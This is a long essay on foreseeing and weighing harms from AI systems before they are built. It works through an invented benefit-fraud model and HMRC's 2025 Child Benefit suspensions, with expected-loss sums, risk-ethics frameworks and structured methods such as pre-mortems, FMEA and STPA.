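In 2025 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, stopped Child Benefit payments to thousands of honest families under a scheme much like the invented one. HMRC matched records instead of training a model, but it made the same kind of mistake. About 6.9 million families receive the benefit, and people who move abroad usually lose their right to it. According to the UK National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), the Home Office compared claimants' details with airline data and told HMRC who seemed to have left the country. HMRC immediately suspended those people's payments and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK.

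In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked payroll tax records and dropped anyone evidently still working in the UK. Of the matches HMRC investigated, 54% turned out to be ineligible. Experienced staff were not available in time for the full rollout, so HMRC used temporary workers. It thought the payroll check was too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process. Nobody carried out a formal risk assessment of that change.

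HMRC then suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. By April 2026 it had found 38% of them ineligible. Another 59%, or 14,156 people, had proved their eligibility or passed a payroll check, and the remaining cases were still open. A few of the 14,156 may not have been entitled to the money, because HMRC had started to accept confirmation by phone without documents.

Many of the mistakes came from known gaps in the data. The airlines' records showed who intended to travel, but not whether they left. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* describes a family who stayed at home because their child had a seizure at the departure gate. Northern Ireland residents who flew out from there and came home across the land border with Ireland looked as though they had never returned. A reviewer who asked how the errors would differ between groups could have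 predicted that problem from the geography.

HMRC had foreseen that it would include some eligible families. It correctly estimated that they would make up less than 1% of recipients (14,156 of 6.9 million is about 0.2%). But it underestimated the severity, expecting them to face a "small additional administrational burden" when some reported a sudden loss of income and great stress. Many received a 14-page form with more than 70 questions, which HMRC had not tested.

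HMRC could undo part of the harm by restoring and backdating payments. It had finished 76% of eligible claimants' cases by mid-November and 93% by the end of December, so about one in fourteen of these families waited at least two months for a final answer. HMRC could not tell the auditors how long families had waited for their money on average because it had not collected the data.

### A formula for the expected loss

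Reviewers can combine their estimates of frequency and severity in one formula:

Expected loss to a group = size of the group × (false-positive share × cost of a false positive + false-negative share × cost of a false negative)

Each share is a fraction of the whole group, which is easy to get wrong because people state error rates in several ways. Suppose that 300 of the invented city's 10,000 monthly claims are fraudulent, and that each claim comes from a different person. The model catches 80% of the fraud, which is 240 claims, and misses 60. It also wrongly flags 10% of the 9,700 honest claims, which is 970. Those 970 mistakes are 10% of honest claims, 9.7% of all claims and 80% of flags. The formula uses the 9.7%, although a company selling the model would probably quote the 10% and a claimant with a complaint would probably quote the 80%.

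Suppose also that each fraud caught recovers €2,000, that each investigation costs €150, and that each wrongly stopped payment costs the claimant €900. The €900 covers things like late-rent charges, borrowing and lost time. It leaves out the benefit itself, which the city pays back after the investigator clears the claim. The formula gives one loss for claimants and another for the city:

- Claimants: 10,000 × (9.7% × €900 + 0.6% × €0) = €873,000
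- City: 10,000 × (9.7% × €150 + 0.6% × €1,850) = €256,500

The €1,850 is the €2,000 the city fails to recover when it misses a fraud, minus the €150 it saves by not investigating.

These figures cover only the errors, so reviewers also have to count what the model gets right. The 240 frauds it catches bring in €480,000, and investigating all 1,210 flags costs €181,500, so the city gains €298,500. Subtracting the €873,000 that honest claimants lose leaves a net loss of €574,500. A budget officer who looked only at the city's accounts would approve the scheme, even though it costs honest claimants almost three times what the city gains.

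The city's current investigators can handle only 200 claims a month, so the €150 has to cover hiring more. Without new staff, the claims flagged in one month would take six months to clear, and claimants would lose far more than €900 each.

A total can also obscure how unevenly the loss is distributed. Suppose that 2,000 of the claimants have irregular earnings, which the model tends to mistake for concealed income, and that they receive 500 of the 970 wrong flags. Their expected loss is 2,000 × 25% × €900, or €450,000, which is €225 each. The other 8,000 claimants lose €423,000, or about €53 each. The total is still €873,000, but a claimant with irregular earnings faces more than four times the expected loss of each of the other claimants.

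An average cost has the same weakness. If 19 out of 20 wrongly flagged claimants lost €300 each, and the twentieth was evicted and lost €12,300, the average would still be €900. At that rate, there would be nearly 50 evictions a month. The city can refund a late fee far more easily than it can give a family back its old home. Reviewers should therefore list irreversible harms separately, as well as including them in the average.

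### Two remedies

One way to improve the proposal is to build a better model. Suppose the developers halved the false-positive rate to 5% and still caught 80% of the fraud, a generous assumption because reducing one type of error usually increases the other. Another way is to keep the same model but continue paying claimants during the investigation. A wrong flag would then cost a claimant only about €100, mostly in time spent answering questions.

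| Invented city, one month | As proposed | Half the false-positive rate | Payments continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 240 | 240 | 240 |
| Honest claimants flagged | 970 | 485 | 970 |
| Money recovered | €480,000 | €480,000 | €480,000 |
| Cost of investigations | −€181,500 | −€108,750 | −€181,500 |
| City's gain | €298,500 | €371,250 | €298,500 |
| Claimants' losses | −€873,000 | −€436,500 | −€97,000 |
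| Total | −€574,500 | −€65,250 | €201,500 |

The better model still does more harm than good. For the good to equal the harm, the developers would have to cut the false-positive rate to about 4.4% without missing any more fraud. Changing one rule in the payment system helps much more, and the city can decide on that change before anyone builds the model.

The last column slightly overstates how well the city would do, because people committing fraud would also keep receiving money during the investigation, and the city might never get it back. But the total would still be positive if the amount recovered from each fraud fell by €800.

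HMRC made a similar change when it restarted its scheme in March 2026. It gave claimants at least a month to send evidence before suspending anything, put the payroll check back at the start, and opened only 50 new cases a week at first. The auditors finished their work too early to measure how much harm this prevented.

Caetano and colleagues recommend letting people contest a decision before it affects them, especially where mistakes will be frequent. They describe a British motorist who received a fine because a camera read the text on someone's T-shirt as a number plate. The notice included the photograph, so the motorist could ring up and have the fine cancelled before paying.

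### How likely fraud must be before a flag is worth acting on

The same costs give a threshold for acting on a flag. Let p be the probability that a flagged claim is fraudulent. If the city counts only its own money, investigating is worthwhile when the expected recovery exceeds the cost of the investigation:

p × €2,000 > €150, so p > 7.5%

If it also counts what an honest claimant loses when payment stops, the condition becomes:

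p × €2,000 > €150 + (1 − p) × €900, so p > €1,050 ÷ €2,900, or about 36%

In the invented case, 240 of the 1,210 flags (19.8%) are right. That is well above the city's own threshold but well below the one that includes claimants. With half the false-positive rate, 33% of flags would be right, still just short of the second threshold. If payments continued, that threshold would drop to about 12%, which the original model would easily exceed.

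These thresholds are particularly useful before development because they depend on costs, not on the performance of a model that does not exist yet. A review panel can work out that more than a third of flags would have to be right, then ask the developers why they expect to achieve that. Rates that high are possible, since HMRC was right about 54% of the people it investigated in its pilot and 38% in its first rollout, although its costs were different.

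The answer also depends on how common fraud is. If only 100 of the 10,000 claims were fraudulent and the model's error rates stayed the same, it would flag 80 claims correctly and 990 wrongly. The city would recover €160,000 and spend €160,500 on investigations, so it would lose money even before counting any harm to claimants. Before paying for a model, the city could investigate a random sample of claims to find out whether it has 100 frauds a month or 300.

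The claimants' loss is the number that the benefits office can most easily skew in its own favour. The proposal fails badly if the loss is set at €900 per wrong flag, but shows a small surplus of €7,500 if it is set at €300. Caetano and colleagues warn that organisations have incentives to underestimate risk wherever they have discretion in assessing it. *agent-risk* (2026), a paper on deciding whether to approve changes to AI agents, also warns that deployers may choose a loss value that favours approval, and recommends declaring the values and the decision rule before anyone reads the results. In the invented city, the panel could ask a tenants' or claimants' organisation to estimate the loss before the office presents its savings.

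People will still disagree about the values. *The risk-benefit task of research ethics committees* defends numerical scoring as a way to show assessors where their weightings differ, so they know what to discuss. For the invented proposal, almost the whole argument depends on a question people can investigate, namely whether a stopped payment costs an honest claimant more or less than about €308, the amount at which the total is zero.

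### Comparison with present practice

The sums so far compare the model with doing nothing, but the invented city already investigates fraud. Suppose its staff currently use their own judgement to pick 200 claims a month to investigate, keep paying the claimants during the investigation, and find fraud in 20 of the claims. The city recovers €40,000 and spends €30,000. The 180 honest claimants lose €100 each, or €18,000 in all, so the total is −€8,000. Staff also miss 280 fraudulent claims.

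Compared with this baseline, the original proposal would make things worse by €566,500 a month, and the version in which payments continue would make them better by €209,500. A reviewer would judge the model too harshly by assuming that the present practice harmed nobody, and would be unfair to staff by assuming, without checking, that they were careless.

The baseline's errors should be broken down by group, just as the model's are. Investigators working on hunches may already suspect people with irregular earnings too often, in which case a model could spread the burden of suspicion more fairly or repeat the pattern on a larger scale.

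HMRC's other Child Benefit enquiries found fraud or error in about half of cases, so it was already investigating honest families, though the first rollout did so more often. HMRC also argued that its scheme was less of a burden than making every claimant reconfirm their eligibility regularly. This is reasonable, because a form sent to 6.9 million families takes up a great deal of time, but the comparison leaves out the income that a much smaller number of families lost.

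HMRC forecast that the scheme and some smaller checks would return about £14 for every £1 spent. Like the invented city's gain of €298,500, this ratio leaves out what claimants lose. But including their losses might not have changed the verdict. HMRC put its gross savings from the first rollout at £60 million. Divided among the 14,156 people whose payments it suspended and who were later cleared, that is about £4,200 each, or roughly three years of Child Benefit for one child. Most of them probably lost much less than that.

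A simple sum would therefore probably have supported the rollout, which damaged public trust and had to be halted by HMRC. The sum would have compared the scheme with having no scheme, when the right comparison was with a slightly different one. The payroll check cleared 5,327 of the suspended claimants once HMRC restored it. HMRC could have spared those families the suspension by training its temporary staff in August instead of October.

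### Who is exposed, who benefits and who decides

Even a correct total doesn't show the relationship between the people who gain and the people who lose. To describe it, the philosophers Hermansson and Hansson designed a model in which almost every decision about risk has three parties: those exposed to the risk, those who benefit from it, and those who decide on it. One person can hold more than one role, and someone who chooses to go rock climbing holds all three.

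The model poses seven questions about the three parties, which Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand (2026), in *Agent-Centred Nuclear Safety Principles for Small Modular Reactors*, set out and apply to nuclear power. Here they are with answers for the invented city's original proposal:

1. How far do the people exposed to the risk benefit from it? Honest claimants gain very little, unless the city spends the recovered money on benefits.
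2. Is the distribution of risks and benefits fair? It is hard to defend, because the city gains €298,500 while 970 honest people lose €873,000.
3. Could redistribution or compensation make it less unfair? Only in part, since the city's whole gain would cover about a third of the claimants' losses.
4. How far do the exposed people decide on the risk themselves? Hardly at all. They can avoid it only by not claiming, and many have no other income.
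5. Do they have all the relevant information? Probably not, as the city has not said whether it would tell them about the model.
6. Are there exposed people whom nobody can inform or include? Yes, for example claimants' young children and people who will first claim next year.
7. Does the decision-maker benefit from other people's exposure? Yes, because the savings go to the city.

Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand value these questions partly because none of them requires a probability, which makes them suitable for new technology whose risks nobody can yet quantify. They suit a pre-build review for the same reason, since reviewers can't yet quantify the system's risks. Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand also note that what counts as fair depends on the moral theory one chooses, so a panel can use the model to see where the unfairness may lie, but not to settle how much of it is acceptable.

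Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, later turned the model into a three-step method. Analysts assign the roles, look for troubling combinations of them, and then deliberate about individual risks and benefits and how they are distributed. *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups* (2025) applies the method to a blockchain technology and singles out two combinations. One is a party that decides and benefits without being exposed to the risk, which encourages risk-taking, and the other is a party that is exposed but neither benefits nor has a say. The invented city fits the first description almost exactly, as its honest claimants do the second.

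That imbalance may be common in AI systems beyond benefits offices. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts, who judged AI users and other affected people the most vulnerable to AI's risks and the companies that supply computing power and data the least vulnerable. The survey collected opinions and did not measure harm.

### Ethical risk

The EU's AI Act defines risk as a combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. The formula above uses the same idea. Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025), in *Ethical risk for AI*, argue that this leaves out cases where a person wrongs someone without harming them. Someone who drives recklessly down a street and hits nobody has done no damage, but has still wronged the people who live there.

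They define an ethical risk as the possibility that someone connected to an AI system will fail in an ethical responsibility towards someone else. People are at ethical risk when they depend on another party's decisions about the system and that party could let them down. Building on the three roles, Douglas and colleagues distinguish four relationships of dependence:

| Relationship | Who holds which role | Example |
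|---|---|---|
| Paternalist | One party decides for another, who gets both the benefit and the risk | A developer of AI-designed surgical tools, and the patient |
| Guarantor | One party decides and takes the risk, and another benefits | Microsoft promising to pay customers' legal costs if its AI tools' output infringes copyright |
| Negative externality | One party decides and benefits, and another takes the risk | The same tool developer, and the workers who 3D-print the tools |
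| Adjudicatory | Three separate parties decide, benefit and take the risk | A regulator, a company and the public |

In the hypothetical proposal, the harm from the system's errors is mostly a negative externality, meaning that it falls on people outside the decision to build or use the system. Economists worry about negative externalities because a decision-maker who does not share the risk tends to take too much of it.

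Dependence can be acceptable, as when a patient depends on a surgeon. Douglas and colleagues consider it wrong when it amounts to domination, a term from political philosophy for power over others that no effective and commonly known rules restrain. In their example of driverless taxis, a passenger depends on the company but has chosen to get in, and the company is accountable to that passenger. Pedestrians on the same street have made no such choice, and apart from traffic law they have no control over how the company's cars behave. The company therefore dominates the pedestrians but not the passengers.

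On this account, the invented city's system is open to criticism even if, by luck, the model flags no honest claimants for a whole month. The actual loss would be zero and the expected loss would be no smaller, but neither figure would capture the office's power over claimants. They would still depend for their rent on an office that could cut them off because of a score, with no published limit on when or for how long. A rule that payments continue until an investigator has evidence would reduce the expected loss and also restrain the office's power.

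The account is less useful when a panel must choose between two imperfect designs, because it provides no way to compare ethical risks. It also depends on agreement about who owes what to whom. If the benefits office denied that it owed claimants an uninterrupted income, the panel would first have to settle that disagreement. The account works best as a check on the sum, because the panel can use it to identify which relationships need rules whatever the total.

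### Whether one person's gain can offset another's loss

Adding the city's gains to the claimants' losses assumes that one can make up for the other. Hansson (2004), in *Weighing Risks and Benefits*, contrasts the collectivist approach of conventional risk analysis with the individualist approach of clinical trial ethics. The collectivist approach accepts an option if the total benefits to everyone exceed the total risks. The individualist approach is much stricter, because the benefits to each person must outweigh the risk to that same person. Hansson finds that fields have mostly inherited one approach or the other without explicitly considering which is justified.

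The case for adding up people's gains and losses is that nearly every public decision leaves someone worse off. A new bus route brings noise to one street but saves time for thousands of people, and a rule that let any resident veto such projects would stop most of the useful ones. Adding also counts every person's loss, whereas the benefits office's own accounts left out honest claimants' losses.

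The usual objection to summing gains and losses is that enough small gains can outweigh a terrible loss. If an eviction is counted as a €12,300 loss, the total favours causing one to catch seven more frauds, however many times that trade is repeated. Money is also a poor common measure, because losing €900 is a disaster for someone with no savings and barely matters to a city.

Prioritarianism answers part of this objection by giving more weight to benefits and losses for people who are worse off. *Toward a Responsibility-Catering Prioritarian Ethical Theory of Risk* defends a version that also considers people's responsibility for the risks they take, which depends on how much they knew and could control. An honest claimant whom a model flags knows little about the risk and has little control over it. Weighting makes the choice clearer in the invented case, because the original proposal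 fails even if a claimant's euro counts for only half as much as the city's, while the scheme passes if payments continue, even if a claimant's euro counts for three times as much.

The aggregative answer, however, already relies on a judgement about who is entitled to what. When the city recovers €2,000 from someone committing fraud, that person loses €2,000, and a strict total of everyone's gains and losses would cancel the two. The calculation leaves out the fraudster's loss because the fraudster had no right to the money. That is sensible, but having made this judgement about fraudsters, the city can't easily refuse to consider what honest claimants are entitled to.

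*Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of experiments that can make viruses more dangerous, quotes Hansson's rights-based view that everyone has a moral right, at first sight, not to be exposed to risk. If this right were absolute, it would forbid driving. Hansson therefore allows exceptions, but only if the exposure is part of an "equitable system for risk-taking" that benefits the person exposed. People accept the risk from other people's cars, for example, because most of them benefit from having cars around.

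The invented case shows how demanding that condition is. Under the original proposal, the average claimant's expected loss is 9.7% × €900, or about €87 a month. If the city returned its entire gain of €298,500 to claimants as higher benefits, each would get about €30, so the scheme can't work to their advantage. If payments continue, the average expected loss falls to about €10, and even claimants with irregular earnings lose only €25. The scheme could then leave every honest group better off on average, but only if the city returned most of the money. If it spent the savings on roads, the total would still be €201,500, but the scheme would fail Hansson's test unless the roads were worth as much to the claimants.

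Some philosophers doubt that a claimant's individual risk is the right thing to measure. *Conceptualising morally permissible risk imposition without quantified individual risks* argues that theories built on such figures give well-meaning people little practical guidance. In the invented city, the same person's risk of a wrong flag is 9.7% when calculated across all claimants and 25% when calculated across claimants with irregular earnings. It would change again if the group were divided by age. A panel can avoid this difficulty by asking what happens to any honest person the system flags. If that person keeps their income and has to answer a phone call, the exact probability matters much less.

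*A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) quotes another of Hansson's remarks, that "real risks cannot be traded for hypothetical benefits". At the framing stage, the stopped payments and the €480,000 in the invented city's sum are both forecasts, but the stopped payments are more certain because the design itself causes them. The €480,000 depends on a model that may never catch 80% of the fraud.

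The original proposal is unacceptable on both the aggregative and the rights-based view. The version in which payments continue is acceptable as it stands on the aggregative view, but on the rights-based view it is acceptable only if claimants share in the gains. A panel can draw on both views without deciding between them. It can require that total benefits exceed total harms and also refuse any design that leaves an identifiable group worse off with nothing in return. Whether the city should also compensate each person it wrongly flags is a separate question.

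### The cost of not building

Rejecting a proposal also harms people, though they are harder to see. If the invented city built nothing, it would miss 220 frauds a month that the model would have caught. The loss would reach taxpayers a few cents at a time, or claimants through a benefits budget that falls short, and nobody would be notified. HMRC can go 16 years without hearing from a family, so a wrong payment may continue for most of a childhood. The National Audit Office criticised how HMRC had run its scheme, but concluded that HMRC should not be deterred from trying new methods.

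Hiring more investigators would do more harm than good here if they picked claims the way current staff do, although hiring often helps more than refining a prediction. The city's staff find fraud in 10% of the claims they pick, and the rate must reach 12% to justify the expense to the city and the burden on honest claimants. The model would raise the rate to 19.8%. If those estimates held up, and if payments continued, the invented city would have a good reason to build the model.

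The weight that missed cases deserve depends on who suffers from them. In fraud detection, a false positive costs one household a large sum, while a false negative costs everyone a tiny amount. Someone who compares harms person by person instead of adding them up will therefore worry mainly about false positives. In a hospital, a patient may die because of a false negative. That patient has as strong a claim as anyone disturbed by a false alarm, so a panel that rejected a useful alarm would have to justify its decision to the patient as well.

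## Methods for foreseeing harm before anything is built

An expected-loss sum includes only the harms someone has listed. Some harms are obvious from a proposal, but others may depend on details nobody has considered yet. Before there is anything to test, teams use structured methods to work out how a proposal could hurt people.

### Stakeholder mapping

The simplest method is to list everyone the system will affect and ask how it could harm each of them. A Microsoft worksheet starts with the problem the technology will solve and how people will use it. The team then lists its direct users and the other people it will affect, asks how it could harm them, and considers how a different design could prevent that harm.

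In *Making the Right Thing*, Jung, Saxena and colleagues (2025) ask teams to name who pays for the system, who uses it, who runs the service, and who else it affects. Advertisers pay for Google Search, the people searching use it, and its ranking affects website owners. In the invented city, a team that consulted only the model's users would speak to investigators but not to claimants.

A list of harm types keeps the team from stopping at the obvious ones. Smith and colleagues use five: stereotyped or demeaning portrayals; unequal access to money or opportunities; worse service for some groups; harm to people's privacy, well-being or control over their lives; and harm to society. Worse service includes the extra work that some people must do to be treated like everyone else. In the invented city, claimants with irregular earnings might have to send in payslips every month to avoid being flagged.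 They would have this extra work even if they never lost a payment, and the expected-loss sum left it out.

### Pre-mortems

In a pre-mortem, a team assumes that its project has already failed and explains why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method in 2007. It usually goes like this:

1. The facilitator asks everyone to imagine that a year has passed since the launch and the project has been a disaster.
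2. Each person spends a few minutes alone, writing down reasons for the failure.
3. People take turns reading out one reason at a time until nobody has any left.
4. The team picks the most worrying reasons and changes the plan.

In the invented city, a clerk might write that hundreds of claimants called on the morning their payments stopped, and that the office has three people answering the phone, which the developers would probably not know.

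Doubters find it easier to speak in a pre-mortem because finding fault is everyone's task. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) describes two common problems with unstructured group brainstorming: people forget or drop ideas while waiting to speak, and they hold back for fear of being judged. Having people write alone first should reduce both problems. But a pre-mortem draws only on what the people in the room know, so the city's developers would not have thought of the phones without the clerk.

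### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is more systematic. Engineers have used it since the 1940s, on military equipment and later on the Apollo missions. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, set out the steps. The team lists everything the system has to do and how each function could fail. It then scores each failure from 1 to 10 on three scales and multiplies the scores:

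Risk priority number = severity × likelihood of occurring × difficulty of detecting

The team deals with the highest-scoring failures first. Suppose the invented city's team considers two failures. In the first, the model flags an honest claimant, which scores 168 (severity 8, occurrence 7, detection 3). In the second, the letter explaining the flag goes to an old address, which scores 288 (severity 8, occurrence 4, detection 9). The second is less common but ranks higher because the office might not notice it for weeks.

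Multiplying the scores can also rank a minor harm above a severe one. A rare eviction that the office would notice quickly might score 10 × 2 × 2 = 40, and a common nuisance 4 × 5 × 5 = 100. A team that worked down the list would fix the nuisance first, so the team should separately review anything with a very high severity score.

A larger weakness is that the team examines one function at a time, so it can miss harm that people suffer even when every part works as its designers intended.

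### System-theoretic process analysis

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is meant to find harms of that kind. It grew out of work by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who argued in the early 2000s that safety depends on how people, machines and organisations interact. As *Beyond the ML Model* (2023) points out, STPA does not focus on how likely a failure is, which suits a system with no track record. Analysts study controllers, which can be any person, organisation or program that acts on something else, and the feedback controllers receive about what happened.

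Here is a short STPA of the invented city's original proposal.

**Step 1 is to name the losses to prevent.** These are a claimant going without money they are entitled to and the city paying someone who is committing fraud.

The second step is to map who controls what. The benefits office sets the threshold. The model sends flags to the payment software, which stops the payments. Investigators examine the claim and record a finding. Feedback comes from claimants' documents and phone calls to the office, and from the investigators' findings.

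**The third step is to look for unsafe actions.** *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) lists six ways an action can become dangerous. The table applies them to stopping a payment.

| Problem with the action | What happens in the invented city |
|---|---|
| Absent | The city keeps paying a fraudulent claim |
| Incorrect | The software stops an honest claimant's money |
| Mistimed | The money stops the day before rent is due |
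| Out of sequence | The money stops before anyone has checked payroll records |
| Too long | The money stays stopped after an investigator clears the claim |
| Ended too soon | The money restarts on a fixed date, while an investigator is still gathering evidence of fraud |

**Step 4 is to explain how each could happen.** The payment could stay stopped if investigators record their findings in a case-management system that the payment software does not read. An investigator would clear the claim and assume that the payment had restarted, while the software waited for an instruction that nobody sent.

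The harm could be worse, because the model scores every claim again the following month. If no one adds the investigator's finding to its data, it flags the same person for the same irregular earnings. The claimant could then lose money every month, even if investigators correctly clear them each time. A team using FMEA might miss this because no single part has failed. The earlier expected-loss sum also left it out, because it covered only one month.

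The city could deal with both problems in the specification. The payment software would have to resume payments as soon as an investigator clears a claim, and the model would have to ignore recently cleared claims unless something had changed. The analysts would then repeat the process on the new design, because a fix can create new problems. For example, someone could commit fraud just after being cleared.

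Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, tried STPA on three AI systems: a sepsis warning for premature babies, an automatic insulin doser, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They found that an AI system's role can change with the rules around it. If a hospital requires doctors to use the sepsis warning, it starts to control what they do, even though its official role is to support them.

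STPA takes a lot of work. For the insulin doser, the lead researcher met monthly with two specialists for eight months. The 30 industry practitioners whom Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed in 2022 thought FMEA and STPA could bring useful structure but would be hard to fit into the industry's fast pace. A city panel with one afternoon could still apply the six prompts to the system's most dangerous action, as in the table.

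### Comparing several concepts

Each of these methods examines a single proposal, and a team can improve a proposal without noticing that another idea would be better. Jung and colleagues cite earlier research in which people rated a design more highly, and were more reluctant to criticise it, when they saw it alone than when they saw it beside others.

One method is a short workshop for comparing ideas. Each idea gets a one-page card that lists the people involved, what the system would do and the data it would need. Working alone, participants rate the idea high, medium or low on each of 15 questions, which cover money, technical difficulty and users' interest as well as harm. The team then discusses where its ratings differ and places each idea on a chart of risk against benefit.

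Fifteen professionals tried this in four teams, playing colleagues at a fictional education company with six ideas to consider. All four teams rated two ideas, an AI that grades teachers' performance and one that watches pupils for cheating, as high risk and low benefit. The teams mostly favoured a careers adviser and a programming tutor.

The teams agreed quickly on risks but argued about benefits, often asking who would receive them. They also rewrote ideas instead of just ranking them. One participant suggested turning an automatic essay grader into a tool that shows teachers example essays for comparison.

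This evidence is encouraging but limited. The researchers chose ideas with a wide range of risks, which made agreement easier, and no comparison group reviewed the ideas one at a time. Most participants also said they had no say in which new products their employers built. A workshop like this can't help much if the people who choose the products don't take part.

The invented city could compare four options: the original proposal, the same model with payments continuing, a payroll check followed by a phone call, and a tool that catches incomplete forms. Reviewers who saw only the original proposal would probably focus on its error rate, but seeing all four would make them ask what stopping payments adds.

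### Help from language models

Early tools that used a language model to list harms were mostly for people working alone. AHA!, from 2023, takes a description of a planned AI system and generates examples of how the system could harm different people. Its developers gave the same prompts to crowd workers and a language model, and the combined list was more varied than either list alone. Farsight, from 2024, shows people news reports of related incidents while they write prompts for an AI application, and suggests possible harms. In a study of 42 people who write such prompts, participants became better at identifying harms on their own.

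Govers and colleagues tested whether AI helps a group. They ran ten workshops with 54 people, mostly graduates working in business or research. Six teams considered a chatbot that offers companionship, and four considered a system for monitoring kidney patients and allocating transplants. Half the teams for each product could call on an assistant that ran on GPT-4.1. It could offer hints, refine ideas, sort notes into groups and look up past incidents. The teams listed benefits, risks and mitigations, meaning ways to reduce the risks:

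| Items listed | Chatbot, with AI | Chatbot, without AI | Kidney system, with AI | Kidney system, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 68 | 29 | 33 | 27 |
| Risks | 96 | 80 | 46 | 42 |
| Mitigations | 78 | 54 | 59 | 29 |
| Total | 242 | 163 | 138 | 98 |

The teams with AI listed 48% more items for the chatbot and 41% more for the kidney system, but most of the extra items were benefits and mitigations. They listed 20% more risks for the chatbot and 10% more for the kidney system.

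Raters with legal or AI engineering jobs, who had not taken part in the workshops, then scored the items. They found the chatbot risks from AI-assisted teams more plausible (3.86 against 3.56 on a five-point scale) and somewhat more severe. For the kidney system, neither score differed significantly. Govers and colleagues suggest that AI helps most when a team knows enough to build on its suggestions.

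These numbers come from very few teams. For the kidney system, two teams had AI and two did not, so one unusually productive group could account for much of the difference. The workshops took place in mid-2025, and today's models are much stronger than GPT-4.1, so the weak result for the kidney system may be out of date.

The findings about timing may last longer. An earlier version of the assistant posted ideas without being asked, and people found this intrusive. Teams preferred to start with their own ideas and turn to the AI when they got stuck or ran short of time, though one participant said time pressure made the group less critical of the AI's suggestions. Fewer than a quarter of the final ideas came directly from the AI. Govers and colleagues recommend using the AI for hints at first, and later for organising and refining ideas.

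They also count it as a success that the chatbot teams with AI felt more confident and were more willing to recommend the product. This is a doubtful benefit in a risk review, because those teams had listed more risks and planned more mitigations, but nobody had built any of the mitigations.

A language model can also help when people don't want to look for harms. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, observed that data scientists at one technology organisation largely ignored its ethics templates. They then asked 29 practitioners to list harms from their own projects, first without help and then after reading two AI-written stories. Some participants read generic stories, while others read surprising and specific ones, such as a story in which a maintenance system neglects a lift because only one disabled employee uses it.

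People who read the generic stories spent an average of 7.5 minutes on the first task and 8.3 on the second. For those who read the surprising stories, the average rose from 5.4 minutes to 16.6. They also added an average of 1.4 new categories of harm, compared with 0.3 in the other group. Everyone saw stories only in the second task, so practice alone can't explain the difference between the groups. But even people who read the surprising stories listed an average of only 2.3 harms afterward, so the stories seem to be a way to get reluctant people started rather than a full review.

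A newer trial is less informative because it had no control group. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) presents a tool that matches a new product with past AI incidents. The 21 participants, who were graduate students and researchers, rated their risk assessment plans higher on all 11 measures after using it, but people might rate a second attempt more highly even without the tool.

### Who foresees what

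Different people notice different harms, although the evidence for this is thin. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) used STPA to study a Dutch city's tool that applies benefit rules and advises caseworkers on eligibility. Six people marked up a map of the system: two city staff, two from civil society organisations, and two who worked for municipal ombudsmen, who handle disputes between residents and the city.

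City staff added the politicians who commission such tools and approve them based on risk assessments. The civil society participants added ways to complain outside the city and asked whether the risk assessments covered the current version of the software. One of them suspected that caseworkers might follow the tool because they were short of time and had to justify any disagreement in writing.

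The ombudsmen's staff added the least to the map, and one objected that it described systems when their work was about people. But one of them also asked what would happen if the city's records were out of date. The researchers turned that question into a scenario in which the tool gives wrong advice based on an old record, the caseworker trusts it, and someone loses a benefit they are entitled to.

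The researchers also read the city's own assessment of how the tool affects people's rights. In it, the city wrote that errors happened but were "so marginal that no number can be attached to" them. If the city treats each complaint separately and doesn't count errors, nobody may notice that many people have the same problem.

The study had two people in each group, so it can't show that ombudsmen or campaigners are generally better at spotting a particular harm. No benefit claimants took part, although they may know things that these professionals don't. Regular travellers from Northern Ireland, for example, could have told HMRC what was wrong with its flight data.

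People and language models also seem to identify different risks. Govers and colleagues observed that the risks the AI listed were mostly about what the model could or couldn't do, while the risks people raised were more often about society and the longer term. This was an impression from the workshops, not a measured result, but it is a reason not to have a model write the whole list.

### Harms that these methods tend to miss

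Harms that cross from one institution to another are easy to miss because analysts have to draw a boundary around what they study. In STPA, they draw it around what the people involved can control. Suppose the invented city's housing office cuts rent support whenever someone's benefit stops. A map of the benefits office would not show the lost rent support, and both offices would have followed their own rules. Stakeholder mapping might reveal it if someone asked who else uses the information that a payment has stopped.

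Slow harms are also hard to foresee, because people asked to imagine a disaster tend to think of a sudden one. The Futures Wheel, one of the methods that Govers and colleagues tested, is better suited to slow harms. The team writes an event in the middle of a page, asks what would happen next, and repeats the question for each answer until there are three rings of consequences. In the invented city, the model might first flag people who report irregular earnings. Some of them would then stop reporting small jobs, making the city's records less accurate. A later model trained on those records would make more mistakes. Each step is plausible, but the whole sequence is much less certain than any one step, so the team should treat the last ring as something to monitor and not as a forecast.

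The use of a system can also change after the review. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon found that standard STPA does not usually consider systems whose abilities change, but developers retrain AI models and customers find new uses for them. The invented city might later use its fraud scores to decide who gets an emergency loan. No one can list every such use in advance, but the panel can record the use it examined and require a new analysis for any other.

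### Whether early foresight is good enough to act on

Many failures repeat known patterns, which answers the objection that the resulting lists are guesswork, too unreliable to justify changing a project, let alone stopping it. Collingridge's dilemma gives a general reason to expect that unreliability, but reviewers can draw on past cases. Systems for catching benefit fraud or error wrongly targeted large numbers of honest people in Michigan, the Netherlands and the UK, and a reviewer of the invented proposal needs only to know about those cases. Reviewers using the checklist by Smith and colleagues ask whether earlier tools in the field have been unfair or failed, and what the new project will do differently.

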